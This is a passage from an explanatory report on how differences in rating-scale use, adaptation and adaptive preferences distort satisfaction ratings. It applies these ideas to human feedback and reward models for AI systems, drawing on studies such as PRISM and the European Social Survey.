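These effects can overlap. Having poorer neighbours might make her feel fortunate and so more satisfied, or it might only change what she thinks an 8 means. Giving up on a clinic might lift her mood, but people can also be cheerful and still badly want one.

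Adaptation and recalibration are especially hard to tell apart. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, write the difference as two equations:

Adaptation: rating = f(h(c, s))

Recalibration: rating = f(h(c), s)

Here c is a person's circumstances, s is the standard they judge by (Prati and Senik write it as c with a bar over it), h is how satisfied they feel, and f turns that feeling into a number. If the woman's circumstances get worse, both adaptation and recalibration can lead her to keep answering 8. Under adaptation, the standard affects the feeling itself, so if her standard falls with her circumstances, she feels much as she did before. Under recalibration, the standard affects only the reporting, so she feels worse but rates more leniently.

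Fabian (2021), in *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data*, gives an example of what a second question can add. New Zealand gives visas to some applicants from Tonga by lottery. Winners who migrated usually earned much more, but they placed themselves no higher than the losing applicants did on a ladder from the poorest people to the richest. When asked where they had stood in Tonga, however, the migrants put their old position 0.75 steps lower on average. It seems they thought they were better off but were now rating themselves on a ladder that included richer people.

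Prati and Senik apply this idea to life satisfaction by comparing how people rate their past with the ratings given at the time. In 1959, Americans rated their lives 6.58 out of 10 on average. In 1964, a new sample rated their current lives 6.81, a rise of 0.23, but rated their lives five years earlier at 5.92, which implies a rise of 0.89. If people remember roughly how they felt and judge both past and present by their current standards, the gap between 6.58 and 5.92 means that Americans had become stricter raters.

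Hardship appears to make people rate their lives more leniently. Ukrainians rated their lives about the same in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018. But when asked in 2023 to rate their lives five years earlier, they gave ratings about two steps higher than Ukrainians had given at the time. This suggests that satisfaction had fallen by almost two steps and that more lenient ratings masked the fall. Kaiser (2022), in *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports*, found the same pattern in a British panel, where what lowered satisfaction usually made people more lenient too. Unemployment and widowhood had particularly strong effects.

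This method's main weakness is that it relies on memory. Prati and Senik tested this by asking Americans to rate their lives and then, two weeks later, to rate from memory how their lives had been at the time. The remembered ratings were 0.12 points lower than the original ones, a much smaller gap than the 0.66 points in the 1964 data. However, they also cite an unpublished South African dataset in which the two-week error was about 0.45. Using the American figure to correct for memory error could therefore mislead researchers who are comparing countries.

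The economist Richard Easterlin thought instead that people recalling the past remember their circumstances, such as their income, and work out how they would feel about them now. An American in 1964 might have remembered a smaller house and judged it by 1964 standards, without recalling how content the family was in it. That would produce the same low rating of the past without any recalibration.

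Prati and Senik acknowledge that they cannot rule out either account, and their correction assumes that no adaptation happens. One version of the correction puts the average American's satisfaction in 2008 at 17.2 on the 0–10 scale of 1959, a figure they do not take literally. They expect the truth to lie between this estimate and the raw ratings, which stayed flat.

Medical researchers have studied the same problem under the name "response shift", mostly in people with serious illnesses or injuries. In a "then-test", a patient rates their quality of life before a change in health, and later rates that earlier period again. Prati and Senik report that one such study of people with spinal cord injuries found substantial recalibration in how they used the scale. Another study avoided relying on memory by checking whether the link between patients' satisfaction and their circumstances had changed,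 but this method can't distinguish a change in how patients use the scale from a real change in their priorities, such as caring more about family and less about sport.

Some of the recovery in ratings after an injury may therefore be recalibration. Even without adjusting for that, paralysed accident victims in a 1978 study rated themselves significantly less happy than the comparison group. People often cite this study for the popular belief that accident victims soon become as happy as anyone else, but its ratings don't support that belief.

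### Sen, Elster and adaptive preferences

Suppose better evidence showed that the woman really is content. Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, argued in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) and other works that this would still not show that her life is going well. His argument has four steps:

1. People who live with lasting deprivation often learn to want little and to take pleasure in small things, because constant longing would be unbearable.
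2. They can therefore be satisfied while they are hungry, ill or unable to read.
3. Hunger, illness and illiteracy make a person's life go worse, even if the person has got used to them.
4. So neither pleasure nor the fulfilment of desires is an adequate measure of how well someone's life goes.

The evidence for claims about how people respond to deprivation is mixed. Sen pointed out in 2002 that people in Kerala, the Indian state with the longest life expectancy, reported far more illness than people in Bihar, where lives were much shorter. He thought education and good health services had made people in Kerala more aware of illness. This shows that self-reports can be badly wrong, but it doesn't show that people in Bihar felt well, since they may have felt ill and thought it normal.

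The conclusion depends on the philosophical claim that deprivation harms even people who don't mind it. Someone who thinks only feelings matter can agree that hunger usually harms people, because it hurts and shortens lives, but will deny that it does any further harm to a person who is content.

The social theorist Jon Elster made a different argument in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The utilitarians Elster had in mind judge social arrangements by how far they give people what they want. But what people want depends partly on what they can get. Elster argued that when people's wants shrink to fit their options through a process they neither choose nor notice, those wants are not autonomous. Satisfying them is a poor reason to approve of the arrangement that produced them.

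Elster objected to how the want came about, so his objection would apply to the woman's lack of interest in a clinic even if the clinic would do her little good. Sen's would apply to her untreated illness, however she came to accept it. Elster did not object to people deliberately training themselves to want less, as a Stoic might, or learning from experience what they like. He suggested that sour-grapes wants tend to reverse when the option becomes available again, while wants that come from learning usually don't.

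Critics reply that overriding such reports is paternalistic. An outsider who marks the woman's 8 down to a 5 claims to know her life better than she does. Outsiders also tend to do this to poor women in poor countries, and seldom to a contented accountant who once wanted to be a musician. The philosopher Harriet Baber argued in *Adaptive Preference* (2007) that many supposed victims of adaptation still want something better and would take it if it were offered. They are making the best of bad options, so there is no distorted preference to override. Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), keeps the idea of adaptive preferences but wants development workers who suspect a case to talk with the person rather than decide for her.

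The charge of paternalism is strong against someone who rewrites the woman's answer, but weaker against someone who looks at her health alongside it. Opening a clinic doesn't override her judgment, since she can choose not to use it. Taking her 8 at face value also has consequences, because a ministry that spends money where satisfaction is lowest will spend it elsewhere.

### What counts as a mistake

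Whether the 8 overstates the woman's welfare depends on what welfare is. Four theories are common:

- Hedonism: welfare is the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience.
- Life-satisfaction theory: welfare is being satisfied with one's life as a whole, by one's own standards.
- Desire theory: welfare is getting what one wants. Some versions count the desires people have now, and others count those they would have if they were well informed.
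- Objective-list theory: welfare consists of goods such as health, knowledge and friendship, whether or not the person wants them. Pleasure may be one of them.

The table shows when each theory would treat the 8 as an error, meaning that it makes her life look better than it is.

| Why she reports 8 | Hedonism | Life-satisfaction theory | Desire theory | Objective-list theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
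| She has adapted and feels well | No error | No error if she also judges her life good | Error if she still lacks things she wants | Error, although feeling well may count for something |
| The numbers have changed meaning | Error | Error | Error | Error |
| She compares herself with people who have less | Error unless the comparison makes her feel better | No error if this is the standard she really judges by | Error if she wants more than they have | Error |
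| She has stopped wanting what she can't get | No error if she feels well | No error in simple versions | No error if present desires count; error if she would want it when well informed | Error |

Some life-satisfaction theorists would change the entry for lost desire of Elster's kind. L. W. Sumner, in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), counts satisfaction as welfare only when it is informed and autonomous, so he too would treat such a loss as an error. Economists usually hold a desire theory and judge welfare by what people would choose under ideal conditions. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions*, write that these conditions can include full information, enough time to think and no temptation. Nobody observes such choices, so in practice someone has to estimate what the woman would want.

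Whether a difference in ratings counts as a genuine difference in welfare therefore depends on the theory of welfare. If a poor group gives higher ratings because its members have adapted, a hedonist will want to keep the difference and an objective-list theorist will not. The only explanation that all four theories treat as an error is a change in what respondents mean by the numbers. Researchers also find this change the hardest to separate from adaptation, so the correction is difficult to make even though everyone would accept it in principle.

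### A pleased user and a weak answer

Suppose a tenant who can't afford a lawyer shows a chatbot an eviction notice. The answer is kind and clear but leaves out the deadline for contesting the notice. She rates it 90 out of 100, while a tenant whose sister is a lawyer rates the same answer 50.

All four explanations could apply. She may be used to getting no help and feel real relief. She may use 90 to mean "better than anything else I can get". She may be thinking of neighbours who had no advice at all, or she may already have given up on keeping the flat. A simpler possibility is that she doesn't know there is a deadline. Roder-DeWan and colleagues likewise list ignorance of what good care involves as one source of low expectations.

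If she misses the deadline and loses her home, the theories mostly agree that the answer served her badly. She suffers, becomes less satisfied with her life, fails to get what she wanted and loses her shelter. Her 90 may accurately report how she felt when she read the answer, but it is a poor guide to her welfare on any of these views. The theories disagree more when a weak answer does no later harm. If a lonely user enjoys shallow conversation with a chatbot because nobody better is available, a hedonist can take the high rating as a sign of welfare, while an objective-list theorist will point out that the user still has no friends.

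The evidence that people with few alternatives overrate weak answers is indirect. It comes mainly from health care, where poorer and less educated people are more likely to accept bad treatment. Applying it to AI users is an inference. Researchers could test it directly by showing the same mix of good and weak answers to tenants with and without access to a lawyer, and having housing lawyers grade the answers. If tenants without a lawyer gave higher ratings only to the weak answers, low expectations or ignorance would be the likely cause. If they also rated the good answers higher, generous scale use or gratitude for any help could also explain the difference.

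## When do these differences change what an AI system learns or how it is ranked?

The harm from generous ratings depends on how the developer uses them. A tenant might give a weak answer 90 out of 100. That does no harm if the developer only wants to know whether she liked another answer better, but it does a lot of harm if the developer wants to know whether tenants without lawyers get good advice.

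Suppose two equally large groups, A and B, use two assistants, X and Y. Members of the same group feel the same about each assistant, and for now ratings contain no random error. Members of A report exactly how satisfied they are, so their rating r equals their satisfaction u. Members of B report r = 40 + 0.4u, which keeps their ratings in a narrow range.

| | True, X | True, Y | Reported, X | Reported, Y |
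|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70 | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| Group B | 40 | 60 | 56 | 64 |
| Average | 55 | 60 | 63 | 62 |

Average true satisfaction is higher with Y, but average reported satisfaction is higher with X. At a true satisfaction of 60, B's members report only 4 points more than A's, so B's formula is less odd than it looks. But a stretcher of 0.4 is at the bottom of the range that Benjamin and colleagues estimated for individual American online workers, so it would be extreme for a group average.

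### One person compares two answers

If a person's ratings rise whenever their satisfaction rises, the ratings put any two answers in the right order. This is true whether the person rates generously or strictly, and even if the relation isn't a straight line. Group B's members rate X at 56 and Y at 64, which correctly shows that they prefer Y. Differences in scale use therefore do little to distort the comparisons that developers mostly train on.

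Random error weakens this protection when a developer derives the comparisons from ratings. Suppose someone likes one answer 20 points more than another, and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10. With a stretcher of 1, the ratings put the two answers in the right order about 92% of the time. With a stretcher of 0.4, this falls to about 71%, because the reported gap shrinks to 8 points while the error stays the same size.

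Rules about ties have a similar effect. When Kirk and colleagues turned PRISM's slider scores into wins and losses, they counted a gap of up to 5 points as a tie. A rule like this is sensible because people don't always give identical answers identical scores. But if a member of group B prefers one answer by 10 points, the reported gap is 4 and counts as a tie, while the same preference in group A counts as a win.

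Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one assistant to the other. Everyone in A picks X and everyone in B picks Y, so a reward model that doesn't distinguish the groups learns that the assistants are equally good, even though B gains 20 points from having Y instead of X and A loses only 10.

### Every group rates every assistant

Averages do take account of how much people care, but they measure it in each person's own units. When the same people rate both assistants, the difference between the averages is:

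average rating of X − average rating of Y = average of b·(u_X − u_Y)

The shifter a cancels out. If B's formula were 10 + 0.4u, its ratings would be 26 and 34, and X would still lead by 1 point. The stretcher b remains and acts as a weight. A's preference for X counts in full, as 10 points, while B's preference of 20 points for Y counts as 8. The average of +10 and −8 is +1, so X wins.

Differences in stretchers don't always distort the result. Writing d for a person's true preference, u_X − u_Y, we can split the average in two:

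average of b·d = (average b)·(average d) + covariance of b and d

The covariance is positive when people with high stretchers tend to prefer X more than others do. If stretchers are unrelated to preferences, the covariance is zero and the right assistant still wins, though by too large or too small a margin. In the example, the first part is 0.7 × (−5) = −3.5 and the covariance is +4.5, which is enough to change the winner. If both groups preferred the same assistant, no set of positive stretchers could change the winner.

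The ranking reverses here only if B's stretcher is less than half of A's, a big difference between groups. If B gained only 12 points from Y instead of 20, a stretcher of 0.8 would be enough. So scale use is mainly a threat when two assistants are close and the groups disagree about which is better. This may well happen when a developer compares a new version of a model with the last one.

Which assistant ranks higher also depends on the relative size of the groups. X has the higher true average only if A makes up more than 67% of users, but it wins most comparisons once A passes 50% and has the higher reported average once A passes 44%. A developer who relies on reported averages will therefore choose the assistant with the lower true average whenever A's share is between 44% and 67%.

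Some people's tendency to rate everything higher or lower can cancel out when comparing two assistants, even if not everyone rates both. If a developer randomly assigns users to assistant X or Y, as companies do in live tests, each assistant gets about the same mix of generous and strict raters.

Shifters matter again with thumbs feedback because it depends on a cut-off. Suppose people tap thumbs-up when their rating, plus an error with a standard deviation of 10, exceeds 60. X then gets a thumbs-up from 84% of A and 34% of B, while Y gets one from 50% of A and 66% of B, so X leads by 59% to 58% overall. If all of B's ratings rise by 30 points, almost everyone in B taps thumbs-up for both assistants, B's preference for Y nearly vanishes from the data, and X leads by 92% to 75%. People who approve of everything or never tap anything have no influence on the result.

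### PRISM's two measures of welfare

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to study what happens when some people's feedback decides which model everyone gets. They drew random samples of 10, 20, 50 or 100 US participants, as well as samples of 100 men, 100 white people and 100 people aged 45 or over. For each sample, they selected the model with the highest average rating in that sample. They then estimated how well the selected models suited the US participants as a whole, and how well they suited women and non-binary people, non-white people and people under 45. They did the same with the UK participants.

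By "welfare" they mean how well a model fits people's preferences, which is narrower than how well their lives go. They measured it in two ways:

- MeanRating is the average score that people gave the model's answers to their opening messages.
- MeanChoice is how often people gave the model the top score when it was among the models that answered.

MeanRating depends on scale use, so a person whose scores run from 5 to 95 affects it more than a person whose scores run from 50 to 70. MeanChoice counts only which model each person scored highest, so scale use doesn't affect it.

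Smaller samples were more likely to choose a worse model. Samples from a single group tended to choose models that suited people outside that group less well. Models chosen by samples of 100 white people suited the US participants as a whole slightly better than models chosen by representative samples of 100, but suited non-white people worse. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that MeanRating assumes everyone uses the scores in the same way, and they report that MeanChoice gave qualitatively similar results. This is fairly good evidence that differences in scale use didn't produce their main findings, although the size of particular effects could still differ between the two measures.

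MeanChoice also has drawbacks. It counts a narrow win the same as a large one, and a model's score depends on which other models it was compared with. The top model among US participants scored only 45%, so people usually preferred one of the other models on their screen.

Kirk and colleagues also ranked the 21 models with several formulas, some based on average scores and others on wins and losses. The rankings agreed closely at the top and bottom but less in the middle, where one would expect scale use to matter because the models are close together. But the formulas also differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that scale use caused the disagreement.

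### Groups rate different things

The shift in ratings between groups no longer cancels out when assistants have different mixes of users. Suppose two more assistants, P and Q, both leave every user with a satisfaction of 40, which members of group A report as 40 and members of group B report as 56. If 80% of P's users belong to A and 80% of Q's belong to B, P averages about 43 and Q about 53. Q is rated about 10 points higher even though users are equally satisfied with both.

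Assistants can easily end up with different mixes of users, because people choose their own assistants, companies launch products in some countries before others, and a model may serve one language better than another. If Japanese raters avoid the ends of the scale, as the survey evidence suggests, a well-liked assistant with mostly Japanese users will be rated lower than an equally liked one with mostly American users.

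PRISM avoids much of this problem because it randomly selected which models answered each participant, so generous raters were no more likely to get one model than another. The average participant rated 14 of the 21 models. Selection was random only for the opening message, after which participants continued with the model they had rated highest. Later scores for a model therefore come from people who already liked it, much like ratings from the regular users of a commercial assistant. Kirk and colleagues used only the opening scores in their welfare study.

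Topics also complicate comparisons between groups, because PRISM's participants chose what to talk about. Older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did. The models also had different strengths: zephyr-7b did very well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in those where participants could choose any subject, and claude-2 did the reverse. A group's low average for a model may therefore reflect what its members asked about. Kirk and colleagues say that their welfare study can't separate a group's preferences from its choice of conversations. Differences in scale use also affect comparisons between topics. An assistant may score higher on travel than on programming just because the users who ask about travel give more generous ratings.

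### Which group does an assistant serve worst?

A developer may want to know which users an assistant serves badly, so as to improve it for them. This means comparing how satisfied different groups are with the same assistant, and both shifters and stretchers affect the comparison in full:

reported gap = (a_A − a_B) + (b_A·u_A − b_B·u_B)

With X, the true gap between A and B is 30 points, but the reported gap is 14. With Y, the two groups are equally satisfied, yet B appears to be 4 points ahead. A developer who investigates only when a group's average rating falls below 50 would miss B's low satisfaction with X, because B's ratings fall below 50 only when its satisfaction is under 25.

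Comparisons between responses can't show a developer which group is worst served, because they contain no information about levels of satisfaction. Liu and colleagues advise developers either to fix a reward model's zero point by convention or to interpret its scores only as rankings. Finding the worst-served group therefore requires ratings or some other evidence, although ratings are least reliable for this purpose.

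### Averages from a few ordered answers

Comparing group averages can be misleading even if everyone uses the scale the same way. The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, examine surveys that offer a few ordered answers, such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy". Each answer covers a range of feelings. To calculate an average, a researcher has to decide how far apart those feelings are, because the answers don't show this.

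Bond and Lang (2016), a draft of the same paper, gives an example with two groups, here called 1 and 2.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 20% | 28% |
| Pretty happy | 60% | 53% |
| Not too happy | 20% | 19% |

Suppose happiness follows a bell curve in each group, and everyone switches from the lowest answer to the middle one at a happiness of 0 and from the middle one to the highest at 1. The percentages then imply an average happiness of 0.50 for group 1 and 0.60 for group 2, so group 2 looks happier. But happiness also varies more in group 2, with a standard deviation of 0.68 against 0.59. As a result, below about the 13th percentile, people in group 2 are less happy than people at the same percentile in group 1.

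Now stretch the bottom of the scale, so that differences between unhappy people count for more. Nobody's answer changes, because everyone keeps their place in the order. One way to do this is to replace each happiness value h with −e^(−ch), where a larger c stretches the bottom more. Group 1 has the higher average once c exceeds:

2 × (0.60 − 0.50) / (0.68² − 0.59²) ≈ 1.75

To judge whether such a distribution is plausible, Bond and Lang (2018), the paper's empirical appendix, compares it with the US income distribution. At c = 1.75, happiness would be less lopsided than income, and lopsided in the opposite direction.

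If both groups follow bell curves, some stretch of this kind will reverse their order unless their spreads are exactly equal, which almost never happens. Bond and Lang found such reversals in nine well-known areas of happiness research, including comparisons between countries and the effects of marriage and disability. Without any assumption about the shape of the distributions, only very unusual data could show which group is happier. Among other things, nobody in the happier group could have chosen the lowest answer, and nobody in the other group could have chosen the highest.

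Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, reply that many of these reversals rest on implausible assumptions. In the example, more people in group 2 give the top answer and fewer give the bottom one, so group 2 has the higher average whatever numbers a researcher assigns to the three answers, as long as they are in the right order. The reversal works only if the people in group 2 who say "not too happy" are much unhappier than the people in group 1 who say the same, and Kaiser and Vendrik call reversals of this kind highly speculative.

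Benjamin and colleagues later checked the assumption with Dutch respondents who had rated their happiness both from 1 to 10 and from 1 to 100. People from different social groups who gave the same answer on the short scale gave similar answers on the long one. They caution that this isn't very reassuring about scales with three or four verbal answers. Thumbs-up feedback is even coarser than those scales.

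Renumbering the answers can reverse a result only when an effect runs in opposite directions in different parts of the scale. For example, as the United States grew richer, the shares of people who said "very happy" and "not too happy" both fell. If the steps between answers are equal, average happiness fell slightly. Kaiser and Vendrik calculate that this decline vanishes if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is 2.11 times as large as that from "pretty happy" to "very happy", a ratio they accept may be plausible. However, no spacing turned the decline into a statistically significant rise, and in German data they found reversals impossible or implausible for almost all the variables they studied.

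The latest version of Kaiser and Lepinteur's study, from June 2026, gives a better idea of how unequal the steps between ratings plausibly are. They gave adults in the US and UK a new version of their slider task, and C, their measure of departure from equal steps, averaged about 0.17, somewhat higher than in their earlier British survey. They now estimate that plausible departures could reverse about 25% of published well-being results, up from about 20%, and that about 60% could be reversed if any spacing were allowed. Precisely estimated results were much less likely to be reversible. Individual differences in spacing were largely unrelated to people's characteristics, which suggests that unequal steps are less of a problem than shifters and stretchers when comparing groups within these two countries.

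So Bond and Lang are right that the answers alone can't establish which group has the higher average, but for large and consistent differences the assumptions needed to reverse the order are hard to believe. Small differences are easier to reverse. Even the true averages in the example, 60 for Y and 55 for X, assume that each step on the scale means the same amount to people. If moving from 60 to 70 meant as much to them as moving from 40 to 60, the two assistants would tie. On an 11-point scale, a departure from equal steps of only 0.06 on Kaiser and Lepinteur's measure could produce that tie. Even perfectly correcting for B's scale use would therefore leave some doubt about which assistant is better on average.

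Medians avoid the problem of spacing, because stretching the scale doesn't change who is in the middle. But with so few answer options, groups often have the same median, as in Bond and Lang's example, where it is "pretty happy" for both. Medians also don't help when one group rates more generously than another. Bond and Lang point out that a question with three answer options can't distinguish men being happier than women from men having lower standards for reporting happiness. In data with four or more options, they tested whether groups used the same cut-offs and rejected that hypothesis every time. The test assumes that happiness follows a bell curve or a stretched version of one, so the rejections could also occur because that assumption is wrong.

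### Changes over time

When the same people rate an assistant twice, a stable shifter cancels out of the change in their ratings, but a stretcher does not. Suppose an update to X raises everyone's satisfaction by 10 points. A's ratings rise from 70 to 80, but B's rise only from 56 to 60 because B's stretcher shrinks the improvement. The developer may wrongly conclude that the update did much more for A.

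Recalibration, a change in how people use the scale, doesn't cancel out when a group's ratings are compared over time. If B's members get used to better answers and become stricter, so that they now report 36 + 0.4u, their ratings stay at 56 and don't show the improvement. Ratings can also hide a decline if people lower their standards while an assistant gets worse.

The 1978 study of accident victims also covered lottery winners, who were about as happy a year after winning as people who hadn't won. Benjamin and colleagues note that this could reflect either adaptation or recalibration. Lacey and colleagues (2008) tested for recalibration among patients. People with a disease rated life with that disease higher than healthy people did, but the two groups gave similar ratings to life with other diseases. If the patients had become more generous in their ratings generally, they should have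 rated the other diseases higher too, so the difference was probably genuine. However, they could still have used the scale differently for their own disease alone.

An average rating can also change because the users have changed. If true satisfaction with an assistant is 60 in both groups, and its users all come from A at first but half later come from B, its average rating rises from 60 to 62. A developer can avoid mistaking this rise for an improvement by following the same people over time.

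### Preferences that have adapted

Comparisons by one person don't always measure satisfaction, although they look like the safest kind of feedback. Benjamin and colleagues review experiments that asked people which of two options they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied. For two free snacks, the answers to these questions were almost the same. For important decisions, such as which college to attend, they differed systematically, and people chose money more often than they expected it to improve their well-being. Choosing between two chatbot responses is usually more like choosing a snack, but some responses concern a person's job, health or home. Kirk and colleagues add that preferences can conflict with a person's own interests when the person is short-sighted or poorly informed.

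Adaptation can change the preference itself. Suppose the tenant with the eviction notice sees two answers, one with kind, practical advice about moving out and one that explains how to contest the notice and by what date. If she has given up on keeping her flat, she may prefer the first, although she would have chosen the second a few months earlier. Her shifter and stretcher don't affect this choice, so rescaling her ratings would still leave the first answer ranked higher. If a developer trains on many choices like hers, the model will learn to help tenants in her position move out.

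## What do existing AI rating data show about group differences?

Individual raters clearly differ in how they score AI systems, but it is much less certain how much of the difference between groups comes from scale use, because most studies don't separate scale use from opinion. PRISM's slider scores are the closest data in this literature to satisfaction ratings. Other datasets record perceived harm, values or attitudes towards AI, but they use similar scales and so have the same problem.

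### Demographic groups in PRISM

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tested whether demographic groups in PRISM score answers differently. For each of 1,394 raters, Raj fitted a straight line that predicts the person's scores from those of a reward model trained on the participants' pooled preferences. The line's offset is the person's score for an answer that the reward model scores at zero, and its slope is how many points the person's score rises for each one-point rise in the reward model's score. Raj then checked whether offsets and slopes varied with age, gender, region, education, political orientation or English fluency. After a correction for multiple tests, the only relationship that remained was between gender and the offset, with gender explaining 1.8% of the variation.

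This effect is small, and the other 98% of the variation is between people of the same gender. Between two groups of equal size, the gap is about 0.27 standard deviations. That is about 2 points out of 100 if offsets vary as much as the shifters that Benjamin and colleagues measured, which had a standard deviation of about 8 points.

The test doesn't separate scale use from opinion. The reward model gives an answer the same score whoever reads it, so women's offsets would be lower whether they liked the answers less than men did or were equally satisfied but rated more strictly. Differences in satisfaction and scale use can also cancel out. If raters with less education got worse answers and were 6 points less satisfied, but also rated 6 points more generously, their offsets would look like everyone else's.

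Differences are unlikely to have cancelled out for every feature Raj tested, so the result is reasonable evidence against large gaps between these groups in this sample. However, PRISM's participants are online workers who nearly all wrote in English, which tends to shrink national differences in response style. The regional groups are also broad. Smith and colleagues found that a quarter of the variation in response styles was between cultural groups, a far larger share than Raj found for any demographic feature.

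### One person, several scores

Some of the variation in ratings comes from people rating inconsistently, rather than from stable differences between them. In *Position*, which questions whether feedback given to AI developers reflects real preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 683 pairs of ratings in PRISM in which one person had rated nearly the same thing twice. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs.

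The rate was higher, 36%, in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Some of those prompts differed in meaning, so different scores could be justified. But even when two prompts meant the same thing, the same person's scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request worded differently.

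PRISM also contains 44 cases in which someone rated identical answers to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One participant gave the same routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 25 of the 44 cases to "non-attitudes", meaning that the person had no real preference but had to give a score anyway. The scores may also have depended on the other answers on the screen. PRISM showed up to four answers side by side, and a plain greeting may look much worse next to a warmer one than next to a broken one.

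Most noise of this kind cancels out in group averages. In PluriHarms, demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained almost none of the variation in how inconsistent people were, so no group seems to be much noisier than the rest. But the more consistent half of raters rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

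A fixed 15-point threshold for inconsistency partly measures scale use. If two people's judgements of an answer each change by 15 points, the one with a stretcher of 1.3 reports a change of 19.5 and counts as inconsistent, while the one with a stretcher of 0.7 reports 10.5 and doesn't. A developer who dropped inconsistent raters would therefore remove more people who spread their ratings widely, and survey evidence suggests that such people are more common in some countries than others. The threshold may also explain part of the 13-point gap, since someone who scores almost every prompt near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

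Consistency checks also can't detect groups that interpret a question differently. Suppose one group takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean supportive. Both see a kind answer that leaves out an important deadline. Members of the first group score it 40 every time, and members of the second score it 85. Both groups pass the check, even though they are rating different qualities. A rater who consistently scores everything higher or lower than others would also pass.

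This example shows a failure of measurement invariance, the property that a question measures the same thing in the same way in every group. To detect such failures, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend comparing the patterns of groups' answers across several related questions, or interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria.

### Ratings of harm

*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a higher score means the same thing across groups of raters. Its main dataset contains ratings of AI-generated images from 0 ("not harmful") to 4 ("completely harmful"). The raters belonged to 30 groups defined by ethnicity, age and gender. Separately, expert raters followed written guidelines to mark each image safe or unsafe.

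Mishra and colleagues compared the groups with the experts using two metrics that each run from 0 to 1. Weighted recall area is the chance that a group scores a randomly chosen unsafe image higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counted as failures.

Monotonic precision area measures whether the experts were more likely to call an image unsafe with each step up the scale. The calculation compares each score with every lower one, adds up the rises in the share of unsafe images, subtracts the falls, and divides by the largest possible total, which is 6 on this scale. The table applies it to three invented groups.

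| How the group uses the scale | Unsafe at 0 | At 1 | At 2 | At 3 | At 4 | Precision area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each score marks a different level of harm | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 0.67 |
| Scores of 1, 2 and 3 are interchangeable | 10% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 90% | 0.53 |
| Only 0 and 4 are used | 10% | – | – | – | 90% | 0.13 |

The last group gets a very low value although its 0s and 4s are as informative as anyone else's, so extreme responding alone can produce a low precision area. Mishra and colleagues list response bias as one possible cause of a low value. Another is that the group sees harm differently from the experts. The metric can't show which explanation is right.

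In the real data, Latinx and East Asian raters had the lowest precision areas, but their recall areas were similar to those of other groups. They separated unsafe images from safe ones about as well as other raters did, but their finer distinctions matched the experts' verdicts less closely, which could easily be due to a difference in scale use.

The group differences vary with the kind of image. For sexual images, Latinx raters had the lowest precision area of the five ethnic groups, at 0.34 compared with 0.45 for white raters. For violent images, they had the second highest, at 0.29 compared with 0.31. Generation X, the oldest of three age groups, had the highest precision area for sexual images and the lowest for violent ones. A fixed response style should carry over from one subject to another, so these reversals make it a less likely explanation and suggest that the groups also differ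 in what they find harmful.

A group's ranking also depends on the standard used. When Mishra and colleagues compared each group with the other crowd raters instead of the experts, Black raters ranked lowest on both metrics. Their ratings were the same in both comparisons, so their scale use can't explain why their position changed. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd may overlook harms that historically marginalized groups notice and the experts' guidelines cover.

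One analysis used a dataset of 107,620 online comments that people had rated for toxicity. People who considered religion important had lower precision areas, while people aged 18 to 24 did best on the analysis's two metrics combined. The comments came from websites popular with young people, who may have understood the slang better. A group's ratings can therefore differ because of what its members know, as well as their opinions and scale use.

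### A model with no opinions

Scale use can also distort comparisons in which an AI system fills in the questionnaire itself. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put 47 questions about values and opinions to ten language models. They compared the models' answers with those of 50,116 people in the European Social Survey, which covered 29 European countries and Israel. For each question, a person's alignment with a model is:

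alignment = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of answer options

Average alignment across the questions was higher for people with more education and income. People who felt most comfortable on their household income scored 0.039 higher than those who felt least comfortable. Protestants scored about 0.051 higher than Muslims, and Swedes scored 0.090 higher than Bulgarians.

These gaps might reflect how people use the scale rather than what they value. Wightman and colleagues therefore calculated scores for an imaginary model that always answers at the midpoint. Its answers express no opinion, but its "alignment" scores still differed between social groups.

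If a model always picks the middle option, its alignment with a person depends only on how far that person's answers are from the middle. Suppose two people answer two questions on a scale from 1 to 5. One answers 2 and 4, each one step from the middle, so the model's alignment with them is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The other answers 1 and 5, each two steps away, so the alignment is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Both people lean the same way on each question, but the second chooses stronger answers. A model that picks each option equally often also aligns better with people who answer near the middle. Its average alignment is 0.76 with someone who always answers 3, but only 0.6 with someone who always answers 1.

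The midpoint model's pattern across groups differed enough from the real models' patterns that Wightman and colleagues concluded extreme answers don't explain their main findings. They think such answers may explain part of the gap for some groups, especially with models that often answer near the middle, such as Mistral Large and Claude Opus (version 4.7 in the main text but 4.6 in the appendix). Answering near the middle may also raise a model's overall score, because the midpoint is never very far from anyone's answer. Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large had the two highest averages, at 0.745 and 0.708.

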